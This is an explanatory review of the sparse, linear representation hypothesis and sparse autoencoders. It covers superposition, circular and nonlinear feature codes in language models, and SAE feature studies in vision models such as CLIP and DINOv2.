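# Does the sparse, linear picture of features in language models hold for vision models?

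## What does it mean for features to be sparse, linear and independent?

According to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, the list of numbers inside a neural network at any one point is a sum of a few directions from a very large set of nearly perpendicular ones, and each direction represents one property of the input. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, took up the hypothesis mainly in work on language models. They built a tool based on it, the sparse autoencoder, which searches for the directions automatically. They now use sparse autoencoders on vision models too, but since 2025 some have argued that the hypothesis only partly fits those models.

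### From an image to a set of vectors

A neural network processes its input in layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes for one piece of the input at one layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has its own activation, and every layer mixes information between tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to images almost unchanged. Its vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each square into a list of pixel values, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a patch token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patch tokens. In the "Base" size of the model, each token is a vector of 768 numbers and stays that length through all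 twelve layers. The model also adds a learned position vector to each patch token, because the token would otherwise contain no information about where its patch was in the picture.

Some tokens belong to no patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra learned vector, the class or CLS token, at the front of the sequence and used its final state to summarize the whole image. Register tokens were added later to fix a problem with the patch tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that about 2% of the patch tokens in large vision transformers became vectors roughly ten times longer than the rest. These outliers sat on uninformative patches, such as uniform background, and had lost much of their local content. A linear model correctly identified the position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. The outliers held information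 about the whole scene instead. On a benchmark of aircraft types, a classifier that used a single token reached 79.1% accuracy with an outlier and 17.1% with an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the models reuse uninformative patches as scratch space. They added a few spare tokens, called registers, to serve that purpose, and the outliers disappeared from the patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) imitates registers without retraining by editing the neurons that create the outliers. For interpretability, this means that a single image produces different kinds of vectors, some with information about one small patch and others with information about the whole image.

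Two models, DINOv2 and CLIP, recur throughout this research. Meta trained DINOv2, described in *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), on 142 million curated images without text. A student network learns to match the output of a slowly changing teacher network, both across different crops of the same image and on patches hidden from the student. OpenAI trained CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), on 400 million pairs of images and texts. An image encoder and a text encoder learn together to place each image's vector close to that of its own text and far from those of the other texts in the batch.

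*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a version of DINOv2 that turns each image into 261 tokens: 256 patch tokens, one CLS token and four register tokens. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers.

### Why not read the neurons one by one?

We can sometimes interpret a vector of 768 numbers by asking what each number tracks. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. But many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they activate for several unrelated things, and in large language models neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be the exception. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also points out that in some parts of a network, including the main stream of activations that a transformer passes from layer to layer, the individual axes have no special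 status. One could multiply every activation vector there by an invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that come next, and have the same model with different numbers in every slot. And if each neuron stood for one concept, the vector could represent at most 768 concepts, where a concept is any property of the input that the model represents, such as "curve", "rabbit" or "left edge".

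Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. The network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of directions that are perpendicular to within a fixed small tolerance grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference. When one concept is active, it also produces small positive or negative values along every direction that overlaps with its own, as though the concepts for those directions were faintly present too.

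To see when a network would accept that drawback, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress artificial concepts into fewer numbers than there were concepts, then recover them. One network had to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two numbers. When all the concepts were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The recovery step included a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the network would be purely linear and would never gain by storing more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that nobody knows how much of this carries over to real networks.

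### The hypothesis in symbols

Fel and colleagues give the strong linear representation hypothesis (LRH) a formal definition. Let a be an activation with d numbers. Let D be a dictionary, a table of c rows in which each row is a direction of length 1, called an atom, and let z be a list of c coefficients, one per atom. The hypothesis holds that

a = zD = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

under three conditions:

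- The dictionary is overcomplete: c is much larger than d.
- Its coherence is low. Coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is 0 if all atoms are perpendicular and 1 if two of them lie on the same line, and it has to stay below some small ε.
- The coefficients are sparse: at most k of them differ from zero on any one token, with k much smaller than c.

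Fel and colleagues' dictionary for DINOv2 has 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, about 42 per dimension, and allows an average of 8 active atoms per token. The number of non-zero coefficients on a token is called L0.

The literature often uses "feature" both for a property that the network represents and for a unit that an algorithm has extracted from the network. An extracted unit, which consists of an atom and its coefficient, may be the trace of a concept, but showing that it is one requires separate evidence.

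### What can fail, and what goes unstated

The definition combines several claims, and one can fail while the others hold. Linearity means that each concept contributes to the activations along its own fixed direction and that these contributions add. Doubling the amount of a concept doubles the length of its contribution without changing the direction. Only the step from concepts to activations has to be linear; a concept such as "rabbit" is not a linear function of the pixels. Linearity fails for a concept whose values form a ring. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work that found such a ring for days of the week in some language models, which compute with a two-dimensional structure that no single direction can capture. These models could still have few concepts active at a time and keep different concepts in perpendicular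 planes.

Linearity means almost nothing without sparsity. Any vector of 768 numbers is a weighted sum of 768 perpendicular directions (the axes), so a decomposition that needs hundreds of terms is uninformative. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, therefore state the two as separate hypotheses and require the number of active directions to be small compared with the activation's dimension d. This test is stricter and more informative than Fel and colleagues' comparison with the dictionary size c. In a dictionary of 32,000 atoms, 768 active atoms would be only 2.4% of the total, but describing the activation with them would take at least as many numbers as the activation itself contains.

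Independence, the low-coherence condition, means that atoms are close to perpendicular, so the reading along one hardly affects the reading along another. It does not require concepts to occur independently in the data, and they don't (fur and ears tend to appear together). But co-occurrence can affect the angles between directions. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, concepts that always occurred together got perpendicular directions when there was room and neighbouring directions when there was not. With even less room, they merged into a single direction. Concepts that never occurred together got opposite directions. A dictionary can therefore be linear and sparse but still contain groups of nearly parallel atoms.

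Independence, unlike linearity and sparsity, also depends on how angles are measured. Yao and colleagues point out that if one stretches or skews the whole activation space, and the atoms with it, the same coefficients still reproduce every activation. Linearity and sparsity therefore still hold, but the angles between atoms can change. A claim about coherence thus assumes that the ordinary way of measuring angles between activations is the right one for that part of the network.

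People usually add a fourth claim that is not in the formula, which is that humans can interpret the directions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) word the hypothesis so that every direction matches a concept humans can interpret. They observe that overcompleteness, low coherence and sparsity are at most necessary for this, and that no theorem derives interpretability from them. Elhage and colleagues deliberately left interpretability out of their working definition of a feature. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding network, has found an important chemical structure that no chemist yet understands, they would still want to count it as a feature. An atom that humans cannot interpret is therefore evidence against the hypothesis as Chiaburu and colleagues word it, but not under Elhage and colleagues' definition.

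Many authors mean something much weaker by "linear representation". *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) studies steering, which means pushing an activation along a direction to change the model's output. It states the hypothesis only as the claim that meaningful concepts correspond to approximately linear directions, and warns that they need not separate into unique orthogonal ones. Yao and colleagues go further and argue that the name covers a family of claims about different mathematical objects. One claim is that a concept corresponds to a constant offset between pairs of activations, as when the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen". Another is that a property can be read out, meaning that some weighted sum of the activation's numbers predicts it. Offsets and read-out weights are both lists of d numbers, but they change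 differently when the coordinates change, so evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call a yes-or-no concept weakly linearly represented if every positive example scores higher than every negative one along some direction, however small the gap. When the gap is very small, the next part of the network may be unable to compute even whether two such concepts are both present. They prefer a stronger condition, that the read-out lands within a small error ε of 1 or 0 on every input, and they prove that concepts meeting this condition can be combined. If a linear classifier picks out rabbits from DINOv2's activations, that supports the weak claim about rabbits. It doesn't test the strong LRH, because the classifier could also succeed if the activations were dense sums, or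 if "rabbit" were a region or a curved surface.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the strong LRH holds, finding a model's concepts reduces to finding D. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to do this from a large collection of activations, while the model that produced them stays frozen. Its encoder turns an activation into coefficients, and its decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation â of the activation:

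z = ReLU((a − b)W + e)

â = zD + b

Here W is a learned table of weights, e contains one threshold per feature, and b is a centring vector, often a kind of average of the training activations. The rows of D are the atoms. Training adjusts all of these together to make â close to a while keeping most entries of z at zero. Researchers report the closeness as R², the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction recovers.

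The older recipe enforces sparsity with a penalty. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients and λ sets the price of using them. Ideally one would penalise L0 itself, but minimising a count of non-zero entries is computationally intractable, so the L1 sum stands in for it. The substitute has a side effect known as shrinkage. Suppose that a single atom is active and its true strength is s. The loss is then (s − z)² + λz, and its minimum lies at z = s − λ/2. The coefficient comes out too small by λ/2 however strong the concept is, and a concept weaker than λ/2 disappears altogether. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) draws the practical consequence that the activation strengths an L1 autoencoder reports systematically understate how much of a feature is present.

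TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) brought to large language models, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises ‖a − â‖² alone. This removes the source of the shrinkage and lets the researcher set L0 directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. The version for vision models in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies the ReLU before the selection, so a token with fewer than k positive coefficients has fewer than k active features. But an atom that is no longer selected gets no further training signal and "dies", so developers usually add an auxiliary loss to revive such atoms. TopK also sets the same maximum number of active features for a patch of blank sky as for a patch of crowded street, a limit that several later SAE designs are meant to loosen.

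An SAE assumes the linear and sparse parts of the LRH. Its decoder can only add up atoms, and the penalty or selection step forces the code to be sparse. Neither loss has a term that keeps atoms apart or makes them interpretable, so coherence and interpretability have to be measured after training. An SAE returns a dictionary for any set of vectors, even vectors with no sparse structure, so the evidence for the LRH is how well the SAE reconstructs at a given L0 and what its atoms look like.

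### Three directions in a plane

The smallest case of superposition shows why the scheme depends so heavily on sparsity. Take three concepts and only two dimensions, and give each concept a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two of these directions is −0.5. We can read the concepts back by projecting the activation onto each direction and applying a ReLU.

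| Active concepts | Activation | Projections | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Elhage and colleagues show that this triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse concepts in two dimensions. When one concept is active, it is recovered exactly, because the interference on the other two directions is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two are active, each is recovered as 0.5 instead of 1, because each subtracts 0.5 from the other. When all three are active at full strength, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is present.

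Different encoder weights would not fix the middle row. A unit that detects the first concept has to output 1 at three points: where the first concept is alone, where it occurs with the second, and where it occurs with the third. These points do not lie on one line, so a weighted sum plus a threshold that equals 1 at all three equals 1 everywhere in the plane, including where only the second concept is active and the output should be 0. No one-layer encoder of the SAE type can therefore get all the one-concept and two-concept cases right. The activation still contains the information, and a slower procedure that searches for the fewest atoms that add up to it, with positive coefficients, finds the first and second concepts at full strength. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes a related distinction between concepts that a linear decoder can recover from superposition and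 concepts that need a non-linear one. In the bottom row, no decoder of any kind helps.

This does more damage when concepts coincide more often. If each of the three is active on 5% of tokens, independently of the others, then about 5% of the tokens with at least one active concept have more than one, and the simple read-out is nearly always right. If each is active on half of tokens, that share rises to 57%.

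The same arithmetic governs larger dictionaries. Projecting an activation onto atom i gives

dᵢ · a = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ), summing over all j other than i

so with k active concepts of strength 1, the reading of any one of them can be wrong by as much as (k − 1)μ. Coherence, meanwhile, has a floor. By a result known as the Welch bound, c directions in d dimensions cannot all have overlaps smaller than √((c − d) / (d(c − 1))). For three directions in the plane this comes to 0.5, which the triangle attains. For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions it is about 0.036. Eight active concepts could then distort a reading by at most 0.25, which still leaves present and absent concepts easy to tell apart, whereas with thirty the worst case exceeds 1 and could swamp the signal entirely. Typical errors are smaller than the worst case, since positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, but a learned dictionary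 need not come anywhere near the floor.

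## Where did the assumption come from, and how well does it hold in language models?

When few concepts are active at a time and their directions barely overlap, the active concepts are easy to recover from the sum of their directions. That explains why a network could store concepts this way, but it isn't evidence that any network does. The idea came from research on vision, long before language models.

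### From photographs to language models

In 1996 the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary of atoms from small patches of natural photographs. They represented each patch as a weighted sum of atoms, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights towards zero. Their method, sparse coding, has the same kind of objective as an L1 autoencoder but no encoder, so it has to search for the weights of every patch separately. The learned atoms were short edges, each with its own place, orientation and scale, much like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. This result suggests that photographs have sparse structure at the level of edges, but because Olshausen and Field decomposed pixels rather than the activations of a trained network, it doesn't show how a network represents an image in its later layers.

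Sanjeev Arora and colleagues carried sparse coding over to language in work published in 2018. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near a given word. A word with several senses, such as "tie", has only one vector. They argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had, and they used sparse coding to recover the senses. Yun and colleagues later decomposed transformer activations in a similar way.

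"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) supplied an argument for why networks would come to store concepts along directions at all. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron computes a weighted sum, so it responds more strongly the better its input matches a template, and its natural output is an amount along a direction. The next layer also starts with weighted sums, so it can pick out a concept stored along a direction in one step, whereas a non-linear code would take several. They also derive why their toy networks needed the ReLU for superposition. Without it, the loss comes down to two competing terms:

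Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction that the network gives to concept i, and Iᵢ is the importance of that concept. The first term falls as the network stores more concepts at full length. The second grows with every overlap, by enough that superposition never pays. With a ReLU at the output and a single concept active at full strength, the second term becomes

Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

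where bⱼ is a learned offset. Negative overlaps now cost nothing, as in the triangle example, and a slightly negative offset cancels small positive ones too.

These experiments assumed that features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues defended the assumption by pointing out that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, and that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. The experiments don't show whether the inputs of real networks are made of sparse concepts, and for images there is some reason to doubt it, since every patch has a colour, a brightness and a position.

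In 2023 two groups trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models and found many features that people could describe. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues scored their features with automated interpretability, a method others had devised for neurons. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature, and the score depends on how well that description alone predicts where else the feature is active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used such scores and also had people inspect the features. They then replaced the model's original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions worsened.

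Deng and colleagues objected that a good description shows a feature to be interpretable but is little evidence that activations are sparse and linear. They tested those assumptions more directly with the normalised loss, which is the final loss of sparse coding divided by λ times the average size of the largest coefficient. For activations that are sums of k equally strong atoms, the normalised loss is close to k. On synthetic data, it tracked the true number of atoms up to about 20 and then levelled off. Counting the non-zero coefficients gave numbers that were too high.

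They applied the measure to several families of small language models, including BERT and GPT-2. The token embeddings, which are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any processing, scored far below random Gaussian vectors of the same length. In four BERT models every layer looked sparse, especially the first and last. These results support linearity and sparsity together. But the measure is less reliable when the true concepts greatly outnumber the dimensions, as they do in superposition, because sparse sums then start to look Gaussian.

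### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, challenged the claim that every concept lies along a single line, but not the claim that activations are sparse sums. They looked for multidimensional representations that don't break down into simpler ones.

The definition of "irreducible" excludes two simpler cases. The first is a group of concepts that vary independently. If latitude and longitude do this, they are two one-dimensional concepts, even if they share a plane. The second is a set of alternatives, such as dog breeds, where only one is present at a time and each has its own direction, even if together they span many dimensions. A circle fits neither case. Its two coordinates constrain each other however the axes are rotated.

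To find such cases, Engels and colleagues grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders by similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. Grouping by similarity can find circles because the sparsity penalty favours learning many atoms spread around a circle, with neighbouring atoms nearly parallel. Two atoms could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for most points on it. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score for irreducibility.

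They then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 month questions. They changed the activation on the token for the starting day, replacing its position on the circle with that of another day and setting the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday questions, so having them doesn't guarantee that a model can use them.

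Later work has narrowed the result. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle of months. When they took the part of the activation that represents the sum in the prompt "6+8=" and copied it into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from questions about months into sums produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases (counting an odd error in which the model gives 114 instead of 14) and never produced a month. In one layer, 28 neurons perform much of this computation for weekdays, months, hours and plain numbers alike. The months form a circle at the input, but the addition doesn't use it. The neurons do write to other circles, with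 periods such as 2, 5 and 10, on which the model represents numbers, so single directions are still not the natural unit for describing this computation.

Researchers also dispute whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues saw that the days sit in separate clusters with nothing between them, but phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B and found that clock times shifted a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When they pushed the activation halfway to the next day along the circle, the model's prediction of a train's departure time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the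 circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Ordinary text gave the same result. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in a weekday and swapped in the other six days, which let them subtract the surrounding words' contribution. What remained fell into seven clusters, and they conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They caution that weekdays are themselves discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

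If they are right, the weekdays are less of a problem for the hypothesis than they first seemed, though still an exception. A dictionary can give each day an atom and switch on one at a time, which is linear and sparse. But seven directions in one plane cannot all be nearly perpendicular. Evenly spaced neighbours are about 51 degrees apart, so their inner product is 0.62, which violates the low-coherence condition. Engels and colleagues propose a revision that deals with both readings. It keeps the sparse sum but lets each term be a small block of dimensions, with different blocks nearly perpendicular to one another. They concede that they found few interpretable examples and cannot say whether such blocks are rare or their search missed them.

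### Codes that use size instead of direction

A circle still lies in a flat plane, which researchers can isolate and edit. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a representation that they could not isolate and edit this way. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single vector forward, so the final vector has to contain the whole sequence.

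A linear solution would store each position in its own subspace. The smallest networks instead gave each symbol one direction and marked its position by size. In simplified form, the vector for the sequence a, b, c is

h = a + 0.1b + 0.01c

The largest component gives the first symbol. After producing that symbol, the network removes its component from the vector, so the second symbol's component becomes the largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, with each symbol as a layer. No single direction represents the second symbol, because every direction passes through all the layers.

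To test which code a network uses, they tried to change one or more symbols in the stored sequence by editing the vector according to each hypothesis. They counted how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Length of the vector | Edit to one subspace per position | Edit to one subspace per pair of neighbours | Edit at the scale of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
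| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Networks use the linear code once their vectors have enough room for it. Storing thirty possible symbols at nine positions linearly would take nearly 300 distinguishable directions, whereas the onion needs only 30. The onion is a counterexample to the claim that networks always store concepts linearly, but it is much weaker evidence about the models people actually use. Its contents can only be read out in order, which suits a repetition task and little else, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for onions in transformers. They do argue that large models may face the same pressure to compress, because these models have to fit an enormous number of concepts into comparatively short vectors.

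### The error that a bigger dictionary leaves behind

An SAE's reconstruction error across all tokens provides a different kind of evidence from individual cases like circles and onions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that this error shrinks as the dictionary grows but seems to level off above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) divided the remaining error into two parts.

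For an activation a and its reconstruction â, they fitted the linear map B that best predicts the error a − â from a. They call the predicted part, Ba, linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. If the SAE were only missing some atoms, we would expect much of its error to be linear, because a missing concept still lies along a fixed direction in activation space. The linear share ranged from 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE.

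In the middle layers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear part stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance when the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude and L0, the number of active atoms per token, was held fixed. It fell when L0 rose. In some other layers it also fell slightly as the dictionaries grew, though too few SAEs were available to be sure.

An imperfect encoder could have caused this, as in the triangle example, where a slow search finds coefficients that a one-layer encoder cannot. To test for that, Engels and colleagues kept the trained atoms and replaced the encoder with a search. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. They also trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about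 five percentage points less interpretable. These small differences fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered atoms, but they hardly prove it.

It is still unclear what the remainder consists of. It could be dense noise, or it could come from concepts that the model combines non-linearly. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concepts, its squared length should be roughly a sum of separate contributions, one per concept, and a linear read-out should be able to predict it. In these models the prediction was almost perfect, which favours the hypothesis. The nonlinear part stayed flat as dictionaries grew, but the claim that it will never shrink is an extrapolation beyond the sizes that anyone has measured.

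### Are the features useful?

By 2026 much of the debate had moved from whether the hypothesis is true to whether sparse autoencoders, the tool built on it, are worth using. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) is a review of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues. They argue that apparent disagreements often come from mistaking success at one of four goals for success at another: recovering the true structure of the activations, finding features that people can describe, identifying what the model itself uses to compute, and being useful for a task.

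Researchers can test whether an autoencoder recovers the true concepts only when they know what those concepts are, and the result can depend heavily on the settings. In one synthetic test with 128 true concepts, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 and only 23.4% with k = 50. Nobody knows the right k for a real language model, so a poor dictionary can mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or just that someone chose the wrong k.

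In practice, the main alternative to SAEs is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen concept. Some studies found that classifiers built on SAE features did better than classifiers that used only the last token's activation. But Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes on SAE features pooled over a whole text. The apparent advantage of the SAE features shrank once the ordinary probes could also pool information from the whole text.

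SAE features have also done worse than a simpler method at steering, in at least one direct comparison. On a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from averages of the raw activations scored 84.5, while the same recipe applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the gap doesn't come only from using SAE features instead of raw activations.

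A successful edit isn't conclusive evidence of how the model works either. The survey describes a case from Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the answer as intended, but only by routing information through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The same problem could affect edits to SAE features and circles.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the concept to detect is already known, and first trying a direction taken from the raw activations when the goal is to control an output. They consider SAEs more useful for exploration, when nobody has a list of concepts yet and one dictionary can serve many questions. That seems right insofar as a probe can only find what someone thought to label. But it is a much weaker endorsement than one would expect if SAEs reliably recovered the true units of language models.

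### What standard should vision models meet?

In language models, the strong hypothesis is a partly successful approximation. Sparse sums recover much of the activations and yield many readable features, but there are known exceptions, and larger dictionaries have not eliminated the remaining error. Finding one curved concept in DINOv2, or some variance that an SAE cannot explain, would therefore show only that DINOv2 departs from the hypothesis in ways that Llama and Gemma also do.

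Showing that the picture fits images worse requires a comparison with language models. An SAE for a vision model might need many more active features to reach the same R², or leave more variance unexplained at a similar L0 relative to the length of the vector. The exceptions might also involve things that matter for nearly every patch, such as position or depth, rather than a handful of calendar words. But a poor fit could also come from allowing the wrong number of active features, so the comparison would need to cover more than one L0.

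## What have sparse autoencoders achieved in vision models?

Sparse autoencoders do much the same things in vision models as in language models. In 2024 Liv Gorton used them to find curve detectors in InceptionV1 that earlier work had missed. In 2025 several groups applied them to CLIP, DINOv2 and larger systems built on CLIP. The groups found features that people can recognise, and could often change a model's output predictably by editing a single feature.

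### Turning a blue jay into a nutcracker

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues investigated why a model classifies a particular photograph as a blue jay. They trained an L1 autoencoder with 24,576 features on 100 million patch activations from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP model. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final CLS token to sort photographs into 200 bird species, and it reached 79.9% accuracy.

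On the patches that showed the bird's wing, the most prominent feature was one whose other top images all showed blue feathers. If the classifier relies on that feature, removing it should change the prediction. The edit goes as follows for each patch:

1. Encode the activation a into coefficients z, and decode them into the reconstruction â.
2. Store the error e = a − â.
3. Set the coefficient for "blue feathers" to zero and leave the others alone.
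4. Decode the edited coefficients into a new reconstruction â′.
5. Add the error back, which gives a′ = â′ + e.
6. Replace a with a′, run the rest of the network, and compare the new prediction with the old one.

Here is a made-up example with three numbers instead of 768. Let a = (2.0, 1.1, 0.4), and suppose two features are active. "Blue feathers" has atom (0.8, 0.6, 0) and coefficient 1.5, and a second feature has atom (0.6, 0, 0.8) and coefficient 1. With no centring vector, the reconstruction is (1.8, 0.9, 0.8) and the error is (0.2, 0.2, −0.4). If we remove "blue feathers", the decoder returns (0.6, 0, 0.8), and adding the error back gives a′ = (0.8, 0.2, 0.4).

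We could have got there faster by subtracting 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) from a. This always works, because the error contains −â and everything the two reconstructions share cancels:

a′ = a − â + â′ = a − zᵢdᵢ

The edit therefore depends only on one atom and its coefficient, and would give the same result even if the rest of the dictionary were useless.

Suppressing the "blue feathers" feature changed the model's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Likewise, suppressing "yellow feathers" changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing a feature for dark chest markings changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler.

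Stevens and colleagues tested the effect of suppressing features in DINOv2, using a linear classifier that labels every patch with one of 151 categories. They suppressed a "sand" feature on all patches of a beach photograph and ran DINOv2's final layer again. The classifier then labeled the sandy patches "earth, ground" and "water", while the other labels hardly changed. Suppressing a "car" feature removed all the cars, along with a van, from the classifier's labeling of a street scene.

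These are hand-picked examples, found through an interactive tool, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such edits fail. The examples show that an autoencoder can find directions the model uses, but not how typical those directions are.

The CLIP and DINOv2 dictionaries also differed. One CLIP feature responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. Another responded to the Brazilian flag, Rio de Janeiro and the pavement of Copacabana, but not to the Argentinian flag. The DINOv2 feature closest to "Brazil" responded most strongly to lamps. Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training on text. That is plausible, but a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

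### Are the features easier to read than neurons?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Mateusz Pach and colleagues devised a score that they could compute for every feature, so they didn't have to rely on selected examples. They applied it to a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and trained autoencoders on its CLS tokens at five points in the network. The dictionaries had 1 to 64 atoms per dimension, and about 20 features were active per image.

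Their monosemanticity score measures how much the images that activate a feature resemble each other. A second model, usually DINOv2, is used to compute the similarity between any two images. The score is the weighted average similarity over all pairs of images. To get a pair's weight, the feature's activations are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the activations on the two images are multiplied. Suppose a feature has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two images of koalas and 0.1 on an image of a ruler. The koala images have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.05 to the ruler image. The koala pair gets a weight of 0.8, the other two pairs get 0.1 and 0.08, and the score is about 0.74.

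Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They showed 71 people a total of 1,000 pairs of image sets, each set containing the 16 images that most activated one unit, and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. The majority answer matched the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was above 90% when the two units' scores differed most, but only 56% when they differed by less than 0.1, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

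The best feature in each autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while the best original neuron scored 0.01. This comparison favors the autoencoders, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features has many more chances to contain a high-scoring one. The averages are much closer. At the model's output, features averaged 0.12 to 0.23 depending on the dictionary, against 0.0135 for neurons. In layer 11, features averaged only 0.03 to 0.06. But even in a dictionary with no more features than there were neurons, about 90% of the features scored higher than the neurons.

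Part of the gap may come from how the score treats units that are always active. The neurons scored almost exactly the same at every layer. If a neuron activates moderately on nearly every image, all pairs get similar weights, and the score is close to the similarity of two random images. Such a neuron would score low even if its 16 strongest images all showed parrots.

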